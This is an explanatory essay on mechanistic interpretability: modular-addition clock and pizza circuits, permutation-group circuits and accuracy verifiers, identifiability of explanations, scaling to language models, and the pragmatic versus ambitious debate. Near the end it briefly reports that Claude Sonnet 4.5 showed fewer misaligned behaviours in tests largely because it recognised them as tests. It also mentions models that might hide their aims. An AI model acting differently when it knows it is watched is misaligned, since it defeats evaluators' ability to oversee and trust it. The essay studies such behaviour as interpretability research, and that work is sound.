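*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that similar networks can solve the task in a different way. It compared two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the tokens are.

The difference matters because ordinary attention can multiply an attention weight that depends on one number by an OV output that depends on the other. Constant attention can only add the two numbers' vectors or, equivalently, average them.

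Zhong and colleagues call the method that adds angles the "clock" algorithm. The network with constant attention uses what they call the "pizza" algorithm, which works from the halfway point. The table shows this for four pairs on a 12-hour clock, all of which add up to 2:

| Pair | Direction of the halfway point | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 30° | 1.00 |
| 8 and 6 | 210° | 0.87 |
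| 9 and 5 | 210° | 0.50 |
| 10 and 4 | None | 0 |

Doubling either 30° or 210° gives 60°, the position of 2. The halfway points of all pairs with the same total lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the total from the line. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle, because their halfway point is always the centre. For example, 10 and 4 (total 2) have the same halfway point as 11 and 5 (total 4).

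If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the logits for answer c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance from the circle's centre to the point halfway between the two numbers. It lowers the network's confidence when the numbers are far apart on the circle.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. They divided how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs the same distance apart by how much it varies overall, and got 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. They also compared how small changes to each number's embedding affect the logits, since the pizza algorithm treats the two embeddings alike and the clock algorithm generally does not. The effects were 99% similar in the constant-attention network and 33% similar in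 the ordinary one.

Much of the evidence for the clock algorithm would not have distinguished the two networks, because both arrange their embeddings in circles, use a few frequencies, and answer correctly. Someone who knew only of the clock algorithm could easily have taken these facts as confirmation that the second network used it too.

Which algorithm a network learns depends on details of its design. Zhong and colleagues trained networks with varying mixtures of constant and ordinary attention, and found that they switched sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention increased. Wider networks switched at a higher share. Many networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on held-out pairs had embeddings that formed clear circles, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers.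 A good explanation of one network may therefore not apply to another that does the same task equally well.

### The MLP as numerical integration

In the pizza algorithm, the MLP has to double the angle of the halfway point. Zhong and colleagues confirmed by brute force that it does, running it on every pair of numbers. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the MLP does this.

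They found that each neuron mainly handles one frequency and has two characteristic angles, one for its input and one for its output. The output angle is almost exactly twice the input angle. If θ is the direction of the halfway point and φ is a neuron's input angle, the neuron adds an amount proportional to

ReLU(cos(θ + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ)

to the logit for c. The input angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore like estimating the area under a curve by dividing it into thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, with a width set by its weights. The exact area is ⅔ cos(2θ − wc), and since 2θ is the total of the two numbers' angles, this is the cosine the network needs.

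This explanation leads to a bound on the MLP's error. Yip and colleagues split ReLU into a linear part, which is easy to tabulate, and an absolute-value part. The curve for the second part is never steeper than 2, so within each rectangle it differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the point where the neuron samples the curve. Adding up these differences, with an allowance for output angles that aren't exactly double, gives a limit that holds for every a, b and c. The calculation takes a single pass over the neurons and doesn't run the MLP on any of the 3,481 pairs.

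The table gives the errors as fractions of the average size of the integral, so a bound of 1 or more would be vacuous:

| Frequency | Actual error | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds are at least ten times the actual errors. Some parts of the curve have too many rectangles and neighbouring parts have too few, so their errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues know of no quick way to prove how much. The same difficulty weakened the shortest proofs for the maximum-of-four model. The bounds also don't guarantee accuracy, because they limit the error in one calculation and don't establish that the correct answer gets the highest logit.

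The explanation applies to most of the 151 trained networks. In 100 of them, every neuron's input and output frequencies matched. These 100 networks had 358 main frequencies in total, and for 82% of those frequencies, all the actual errors were below 0.1. The median bound for that group was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a bound that doesn't use the integration account.

### When the outputs point to the wrong algorithm

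Yip and colleagues also found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variation in their pizza network's logits, while the pizza formula explained only 86%. Anyone who chose the explanation that fit the outputs better would have chosen the wrong one.

The reason is that most neurons also carry a small amount of a second frequency, twice the first. On the 12-hour clock, doubling the frequency changes each step from 30° to 60°. The numbers 10 and 4, which were opposite each other, are now both at 240°, and 11 and 5 are both at 300°. The second circle therefore separates exactly the pairs that the first one does not separate. It strengthens the pizza logits where they are weak, so the total looks like the output of a clock. When Yip and colleagues considered only the absolute-value part of ReLU, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the clock formula 85%.

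A researcher's choice of mathematical tools can also make an algorithm look more complicated than it is. Earlier work on modular multiplication found that networks seemed to need every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to a Fourier transform designed for addition. With the version designed for multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out, and the analysis shows that the network converts multiplication into addition.

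It does this by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 is 12 and 12 − 7 is 5. The earlier finding that all the frequencies were present was accurate but a poor guide to the algorithm.

### Three accounts of combining permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Suppose y swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, and x swaps those in places 2 and 3. Doing y and then x moves the object in place 1 to place 2 and then to place 3. Doing x and then y moves it only to place 2, so the order matters, unlike in addition.

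Researchers have trained small networks to combine two permutations, x and y. These networks have no attention. They add a vector for x to a vector for y, apply ReLU, and convert the result into 120 logits.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explains such networks using representations, which assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two permutations. On this account, the network turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. The main evidence is that each neuron's weights are combinations of the entries of a single irreducible representation, one that can't be split into smaller ones.

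*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied the same task and reached a different conclusion. On this account, each neuron tests for one feature of the result, such as whether the object in place 1 ends up in place 3. This depends only on where y moves that object and from which place x moves an object to place 3. All the permutations that agree on such a detail form a coset, and the neuron responds to them all in the same way. If the result has the feature, the contributions from x and y cancel and the neuron outputs zero. Otherwise, it raises the logits of permutations that lack the feature.

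Wu and colleagues found a structure that both accounts had missed. In one type of circuit, there is a neuron for each of the 25 combinations of a starting place j and a finishing place i. The weights also give each of the five places a value. The neuron's activity is

ReLU(value of the place x moves to i − value of the place to which y moves j)

When the neuron is active, it lowers the logits of all answers that move j to i, relative to the others. If x and y together move j to i, the two places in the formula are the same and the neuron outputs zero, so it never penalises the correct answer.

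Every wrong answer is penalised, provided the five values are all different. For example, if the values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and x and y are the ones from the example above, the correct result moves the object in place 2 to place 1. A wrong answer that leaves this object in place 2 loses 2 units, because x moves place 3 to place 2 and y moves place 2 to place 1, which gives a difference of 3 − 1 = 2. Every wrong answer has a positive difference for at least one object, because the five differences for any answer add up to zero, so if they aren't all zero, at least one must be positive.

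The new account fits both earlier ones at the level of individual neurons. Wu and colleagues proved that a set of weights has the structure they describe exactly when it combines entries of one irreducible representation and is also constant on cosets. S₅ has two irreducible representations that use 4 by 4 matrices, and the new account helps explain why networks learn one much more often than the other, which the representation account had left unexplained. In the new account, a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and at least 100 for the rare one.

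### Turning the accounts into proofs

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used each as the basis for a verifier, a program that returns a guaranteed accuracy. The verifier for the new account works as follows:

1. It receives a label for each neuron, found beforehand, giving its representation and its place in the structure.
2. It checks that the labels describe a valid structure, for instance that the values of the five places are the same for all the neurons in a circuit.
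3. It builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly.
4. It runs the idealised network on one pair of permutations. The account implies that the margin is the same for every pair, so one run is enough.
5. For each pair, it calculates the most by which the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones, using the differences between their weights.
6. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

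For example, if the idealised margin is 10 and switching to the real logits can reduce it by at most 6, the real margin is at least 4. A poor explanation produces an idealised network far from the real one, so the lower bound on the margin is smaller but still valid.

The verifier's running time grows with the square of the number of permutations, while the running time of brute force grows with the cube. For networks trained on S₅, which has 14,400 possible pairs of permutations, the verifier took 0.75 seconds and brute force took 2.20 seconds. The verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 trained networks.

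The verifier for the coset account replaces each neuron's weights with their averages over the cosets and takes the worst case for everything the account leaves open. For example, the account requires only that a neuron's response isn't zero when the result lacks its feature, but a network whose responses were nearly zero would perform badly. The guaranteed accuracy was 0% in every experiment. The idealised networks had positive margins, but the possible differences between them and the real networks were much larger. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from the representation account either. It treats the ReLU step as a black box, so a verifier based on it would have to run that step on every pair.

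Stander and colleagues tested the coset account with interventions, and the results were consistent with it. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no cosets that a network could use this way, yet every intervention had an effect in the same direction as in the original tests. For example, reversing the sign of one number's vector reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it almost unchanged. So although the tests could have counted against the coset account, passing them was weak evidence for it. A more specific test, such as swapping permutations that a neuron should treat alike under the coset account, would probably have been more informative.

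### The networks without a good bound

The other 55 networks had guaranteed accuracies below 95%, for two reasons. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 45 of these networks didn't fit the new account. In some, the values of the places were inconsistent across the neurons in a circuit. These networks tended to have higher losses and larger weights, so training may have stopped at a poor solution. In others, some of the neurons that the account requires were missing. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer neurons, much as the pizza network approximates an integral.

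About ten networks fit the account but still had weaker bounds. The reported averages imply that their guarantees averaged between 54% and 77%. These bounds are probably weaker because the verifier's worst-case assumptions are too pessimistic.

A low bound doesn't show which of these reasons applies, so someone has to examine the network. But a low bound did lead Wu and colleagues to look for a problem that the earlier observations would not have exposed. Every network they examined, including those the new account doesn't explain, had the properties reported by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues. Those properties therefore hold for more networks than the new account does, but they are not enough to explain why a network gets the right answers.

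The new account is also less successful on some other groups. It failed to describe 48% of networks trained on the permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on A₅, which contains half the permutations in S₅.

### Thousands of explanations of one network

In the cases above, researchers eventually found evidence that favoured one account. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) asks whether the usual tests reliably rule out all but one. It borrows the term "identifiability" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. In the paper, an explanation is identifiable if no incompatible explanation of the same behaviour meets the same standards.

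They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs. The network is small enough to search exhaustively, which they did in two ways.

An exhaustive search found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each neuron in a circuit was then interpreted as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activity. The circuits had 536 such interpretations on average, or about 45,500 in total.

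Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the algorithms' intermediate steps. They tested each match with the kind of swaps used in causal abstraction and found 159 matches with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

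The explanations disagree less than these totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit, and the first two differ only in the final gate, which is "not P" in one and "Q and not P" in the other. These gates give different outputs only when P and Q are both false, which never happens in that circuit. Many of the other interpretations probably differ in similarly minor ways.

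The tests also reject many explanations. Méloux and colleagues tried all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain length on another XOR network, and only four passed the swap test. But the objection requires only two incompatible explanations that pass.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies, one of which is that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. This reply is reasonable when people use an explanation to predict behaviour it has been tested on. It is weaker when they want to edit the network or anticipate its behaviour on new inputs, because two explanations that agree on every test so far may predict different results in those cases.

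Another reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that this didn't narrow the choice to one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that using one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an explanation that describes an entirely different algorithm. They see more promise in stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and to justify anything it leaves out. They also suggest combining several kinds of test.

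### Compression without uniqueness

Compact proofs are one such stricter standard, because the verifier must allow for the effect of every weight. They establish that 45 of the S₅ networks have an accuracy of at least 95%, whether or not one accepts the explanation. The results also favour the new account over the coset account as a way of compressing these networks. The two verifiers' running times grow at the same rate, but the new account's verifier guarantees 50% accuracy on average, compared with 0% for the coset verifier.

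Even this comparison depends partly on how skilfully the researchers wrote each verifier. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their pessimistic assumptions about the coset account may have been unnecessary. Someone could still find a better proof based on cosets, so the result is stronger evidence for the new account than against the old one.

A proof does not show that an explanation is unique. Wu and colleagues also describe their circuit as a plane that separates the correct answer's matrix from all the others. This is the same calculation in different words, so the same verifier would give the same guarantee. Two explanations that disagreed about a network's internal steps could also lead to equally short proofs with equally good bounds, and the method would provide no way to choose between them.

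The XOR network is an extreme case because, with noise-free inputs, brute force takes only four runs, which leaves almost nothing for an explanation to compress. Proof length can separate rival explanations only when a task has enough inputs for a better explanation to save work.

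## How far small-model proofs carry to larger models

A language model has far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so a good explanation of one could save an enormous amount of work. But Gross, Wu and their colleagues proved accuracy guarantees only for networks with at most one layer of attention. What their results mean for larger models depends on whether those models use the same mechanisms, whether the same methods can find them, and whether anyone can still prove how well the models perform. The answers can differ, since a larger model may use a familiar mechanism even if nobody can prove how well it performs.

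### What depth does to attention and output

In the maximum-of-four model, the rows and columns of the QK and OV tables correspond to tokens because the head takes only embeddings as input. A second-layer head also receives whatever the first-layer heads have added. The vector at the position of token 52 may therefore contain information about other tokens, so a row labelled "52" no longer fully describes it.

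One head's output can affect a later head through the later head's query, key or value matrix. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it passes on.

If the attention patterns are held fixed, an attention-only model is still a sum over paths. At each layer, a path can either skip the heads or pass through one of them. With H heads in each of L layers, the number of paths is

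(1 + H)^L

Two layers of 12 heads give 13² = 169 paths: the direct path, 24 paths through one head, and 144 through one head in each layer. Twelve layers of 12 heads, as in GPT-2 small, give 13¹² paths, or about 2.3 × 10¹³. Each path has its own table from tokens to logits.

Most of these paths may hardly matter. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a two-layer model by running it several times with the same attention patterns. They first set every head's output to zero, which left only the direct path, and recorded what each head would have added. They then ran the model again with those recorded outputs inserted, which restored the paths through one head but not those through two. Adding the two-head paths lowered the loss only slightly, though they thought such paths could matter more in larger models.

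Treating the attention patterns as fixed also doesn't explain where they come from. In a second layer with 12 heads before it, the query and key can each draw on 13 routes, so each attention score splits into 13 × 13 products, even before positions are separated out.

MLPs cause a different problem because an MLP's response to the sum of two vectors is generally not the sum of its responses to each. Even with fixed attention, there is no longer a fixed table from attended token to logits. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many heads interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues conclude that less than a third of the parameters can be understood without accounting for the MLPs.

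Layer normalisation makes even simple contributions depend on each other. A simplified version divides the final vector by its length. If one head adds 3 in one direction and another adds 4 at right angles, the length is 5, so the first head contributes 3/5 = 0.6. Without the second head, the length would be 3 and the first head would contribute 1. Researchers can hold the divisor fixed, as they do with attention weights, but the contributions they calculate apply only to the input that produced that divisor.

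### Induction heads

Composition lets a model do things that one layer cannot. The best-known example is the induction head. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, an induction head raises the logit for "Sally". In the simplest version, this takes two heads:

1. A first-layer head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token. The position of "Sally" now also records that the previous token was "Aunt".
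2. At the second "Aunt", a second-layer head's query matches this record in the key at "Sally", so the head attends there.
3. The second head's OV circuit copies "Sally" to the logits.

A table made from the second head's query and key matrices and the embeddings would miss this, because "Aunt" and "Sally" don't have to match each other. The relevant table also includes the value and output matrices of the first head, V₁ and O₁:

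E Q Kᵀ (V₁O₁)ᵀ Eᵀ

In the induction heads' QK table, rows stand for the current token and columns for the token before the attended one. If the explanation is right, tokens should match themselves, and the table's eigenvalues should be mostly positive. Elhage and colleagues found mostly positive eigenvalues in both this table and the heads' OV tables. The heads also worked on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together could not help.

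The joint argument about attention and output therefore still works for a two-layer model, but the part about attention now depends on another head's output. The argument gets harder to make when many heads contribute to one match, or when an MLP changes the information on the way.

### Why logit contributions can mislead

In a deep model, researchers often estimate a head's logit contribution by applying the unembedding directly to its output, which ignores the head's effect on later layers. This method would give the first head in an induction pair almost no credit for the answer, even though the second head depends on it to attend to the right position.

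Later layers can also erase what a head adds. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons clear information from the residual stream by adding its negative. If an early head adds 5 to a logit and a later head subtracts 4 of it, only 1 remains, so the first head's contribution of 5 overstates its effect on the answer.

Other heads can make up for a missing one. If a head adds 5 to the correct logit, but removing it causes a backup head to add 4, ablation shows a loss of only 1. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small behave this way, and *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced further redundant paths in the same circuit. In the maximum-of-four model, only the unembedding comes after the head, so nothing can erase the head's output or make up for its removal.

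Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, ran into the same problem in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had to alter about 3% to 10% of its heads to change its answer. When they froze all the other heads' attention patterns, altering fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. They suspect that without this freezing, later heads start attending to the token that the altered heads now ignore.

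### Explaining attention in a language model

Kamath and colleagues used features instead of tokens as the units of explanation. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that is active on something recognisable, such as first names. They found features with sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that approximate each vector as a sum of a few features from a long list.

When the query and key sides are both written as sums of features, an attention score splits into one term for each pair of features, plus terms for biases and leftover error. The same algebra splits the scores of small models into products of tokens and positions.

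Kamath and colleagues described the residual stream separately at each layer to avoid counting paths through many heads. Every link in the explanation therefore crosses only one layer, but links through MLPs are then no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copied "Sally" attended to it partly because it was a name and partly because it was an aunt or uncle's name. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features in these heads' keys, the model suggested common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

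Kamath and colleagues also studied how the model answered a prompt about whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they did not match. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

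These explanations hold up under interventions, but only on individual prompts. They don't establish the model's accuracy, even on questions of the same kind. They also explain each attention score separately, although softmax makes the attention each token receives depend on all the scores. To show why a head attended more to one token than to others, someone still has to inspect the other tokens' scores by hand. In a multiple-choice example, the researchers could show that the model attended to the option it had marked as correct, but much of the process that marked it was hidden in the autoencoders' errors.

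*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which queries and keys are compared into a few readable, low-rank parts. An attention score is high when the query and key align within these parts. The researchers checked the method in a simplified setting before using it on large language models. The result resembles the description of the maximum-of-four model's attention, but with several patterns instead of a single rank-one pattern. The method makes attention readable, but explaining the model's answer would still require an analysis of the output.

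### Simpler weights

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to explain. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed the rest of the model at its average activity over the training data. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary (dense) models with the same overall loss.

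One circuit uses only nine connections to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. An early MLP produces two signals at the opening mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so the last position attends to the opening mark and copies its type. These steps give a complete argument from attention to output in a model with many layers.

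Three results support this circuit. It can do the task alone, removing it severely damages the full model's performance, and manual changes to its activity had the expected effects. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing activity at its average is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would need some form of causal scrubbing.

Sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and nobody has yet scaled them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. The explanations also apply to models trained to be explained, and so does Somani's verified circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small.

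To connect sparse models to ordinary dense ones, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. Both results are early evidence that the two models store some information in corresponding ways, but they don't show that the models run the same circuit.

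*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of dense models. An explanation of each weight is more detailed than a circuit for one task, but someone would still have to combine the explanations to account for the model's answers.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) wrote each weight matrix of a dense language model with four layers and 67 million parameters as a sum of rank-one pieces. They trained the pieces so that only a few are needed on any input. Removing the others in any combination, wholly or partly, should then leave the output unchanged. During training, they searched adversarially for the removals that changed the output most.

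Of these methods, this one comes closest to pessimal ablation. Surviving the search is stronger evidence than surviving random removals, but it isn't a guarantee, because the search can miss the worst combination, which a proof has to bound.

The pieces also suggest that heads are not always the right units for explaining attention, because most of the pieces in attention layers spanned several heads. Computing a QK and an OV table for each head would split such a piece into fragments, and it might be that none of them is readable alone.

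### Do larger models use the same mechanisms?

Small models can solve a task in ways that larger ones don't. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2026) trained tiny models on a simplified version of the task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. After "John Mary Mary", for example, the model must output "John", the name that isn't repeated.

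One head was not enough to tell the names apart, but a one-layer model with two heads was right every time. One head attends to the two names where they first appear, and its output points roughly towards "correct name plus wrong name". The other attends to the repetition and to the name that isn't repeated, and its output points roughly towards "correct name minus wrong name". When the model adds the two outputs, the wrong name cancels. If the first head adds 3 to both names' logits, and the second adds 3 to the correct name's logit and subtracts 3 from the wrong name's, the totals are 6 for the correct name and 0 for the wrong one.

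Adhikari notes that the heads' roles are not fully separate, because the second head's output also points partly towards the sum. The perfect score is easy to prove, but it covers only the 60 inputs that six names and two possible orders allow, and the model saw all of them in every training batch.

By comparison, Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads and is still incomplete. Adhikari suggests that models trained on many tasks at once may develop more complicated circuits than a single task requires. But GPT-2 small also has a harder job, since it has to recognise from ordinary English that a name should come next. We can't tell from this comparison how much each explanation contributes. It does show that finding the simplest mechanism for a task is not enough to predict what a language model does.

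A small change in design can alter the mechanism. Adhikari trained another model with two layers of one head each, which performed about as well as the model with both heads in one layer. The second head used the first head's output mainly to form its queries and keys, which heads in the same layer can't do.

Induction heads have carried over better. Elhage and colleagues report that large models form many of them the way two-layer models do, by combining a head that attends to the previous token with a later head. Kamath and colleagues found both steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though its heads matched on the kind of name as well as on the preceding word. The two-layer account was right in outline, but it would not have predicted which features mattered.

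A mechanism can also carry over from a sparse model to a dense one. Gao and colleagues studied a circuit that determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a later head uses a threshold on that average to detect a nested list. A long list should dilute the average, and the full sparse model did fail on longer nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

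This is better evidence than a high ablation score on familiar inputs, because the explanation led to a prediction about new ones. It still doesn't establish that the dense models use the same circuit, since other methods of counting brackets might also get worse as lists grow.

### Turning features into a proof

Proofs scale badly partly because researchers have had to design one for each kind of model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* describes a way to generate proofs automatically using crosscoders. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that encodes the activations of many layers together as one list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and reconstructs every layer's activations from that list.

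In the main experiments, the crosscoder had 1,536 features and reconstructed activity at 17 points in a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. A proof based on it would work like this:

1. Store the feature strengths for every example in a dataset.
2. Use them to reconstruct the last layer and calculate the loss the model would have if the reconstruction were perfect.
3. Measure how far the reconstructed first layer is from the model's actual embeddings.
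4. Bound how much this error can grow at each later layer.

The last step uses the inequality

error after layer ≤ K × error before layer + new error

K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. The new error measures how badly the features describe what the layer does. If the first layer's error is 0.1, K is 3 and each later layer adds 0.1 of new error, the bound rises to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over the next three layers. The same build-up of worst cases weakened the shortest proofs for the maximum-of-four model.

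The proof treats features separately so that it can bound the new error without running the layer on every example. This works only if the features hardly interact. Suppose one feature adds 2 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 1.5. ReLU outputs 0.5 when both are present, but the proof keeps only the largest feature at each neuron, which gives an output of 2. The error is 1.5, the size of the omitted feature's contribution.

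The researchers could get useful bounds for single MLP layers this way, but the error terms are too large to give a useful bound on a whole model. They have worked out the interactions in detail only for MLPs, not for attention or layer normalisation. Even a good bound would apply only to the dataset the crosscoder encoded, whereas the proofs for the maximum-of-four model covered every possible list.

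Training can reduce the interactions. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature made up an average of 30% of the total feature input to a neuron, ignoring signs. A penalty on the other features raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The researchers then removed all but the largest feature at each neuron on each token. In the second layer, a crosscoder trained with the penalty kept about 60% of the MLP performance it recovered with all its features, compared with 10% for an ordinary one.

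The 60% is a share of the performance the crosscoder recovers, which may be much less than the model's own. Using all their features, the crosscoders recovered over 90% of the performance in the first layer but only 13% in the last. A much stronger penalty also halved the amount recovered in the second layer. The penalty makes features easier to treat separately, but they still don't fully explain the model.

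Gross told Filan in 2025 that nothing the team had met so far looked like a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs. Gross thinks non-linear steps seem the hardest parts of a network to compress, so they need the most study. The lack of an apparent obstacle is a reason to keep trying, but nobody has yet produced a useful guarantee for a whole language model.

### Is full understanding the right aim?

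Some researchers think it is not worth waiting for such results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team gave up on near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measures progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tests that stand in for the larger goal.

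The main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They learned this without knowing the model's whole algorithm.

The team also drew on its own experience. It spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activity, but found it hard to tell how much a smaller error mattered. It learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* does not rule out that ambitious work could succeed with more time, nor does it say such work should stop.

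Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was blunter in an interview with the podcast host Wiblin. He said that models are too messy for people to understand them well enough to give the robust guarantees some hope for. Wiblin's summary says that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". Work on small models also gives this view some support, since ARC still has no adequate mechanistic estimate for a network with 432 parameters.

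In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, defends the original goal. Gao argues that understanding matters most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model might be hiding its aims. Gao compares seeking this understanding to using a debugger, which shows a program's internal state, instead of guessing at a fault from printed messages. Knowing why a safety method works should also help people predict whether it will work on future models.

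Gao thinks the field can measure its progress even without an agreed definition of full understanding. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker tests and gradually make them harder. As evidence of progress, Gao cites sparse circuits that explain behaviours with around half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas explaining a behaviour of about the same complexity in GPT-2 small took more than two dozen whole heads. Gao acknowledges that this compares models trained to be simple with one that was not.

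A commenter on the post objected that nobody could answer questions about a large model with certainty, because they would have to show that no hidden structure in it changes the answer. Well-supported estimates are also hard to get in practice, because some heads counteract others and some compensate when others fail. The commenter asked how the ambitious goal differs from the pragmatic one if estimates are enough. Compact proofs partly answer this, because they measure the strength of an explanation with a number that researchers can try to improve.

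*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* agrees with the pragmatic camp that research needs to be tied to actual behaviour and data, but says that both camps miss something.

Gao doesn't expect sparse training to work directly on the largest models. The plan is to build an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, then use what is learned from it to build an interpretable GPT-2. The plan depends on the same mechanisms recurring in larger models. Induction heads are an encouraging precedent, but the two-head solution to the name task suggests that a larger model may not learn the simplest mechanism.
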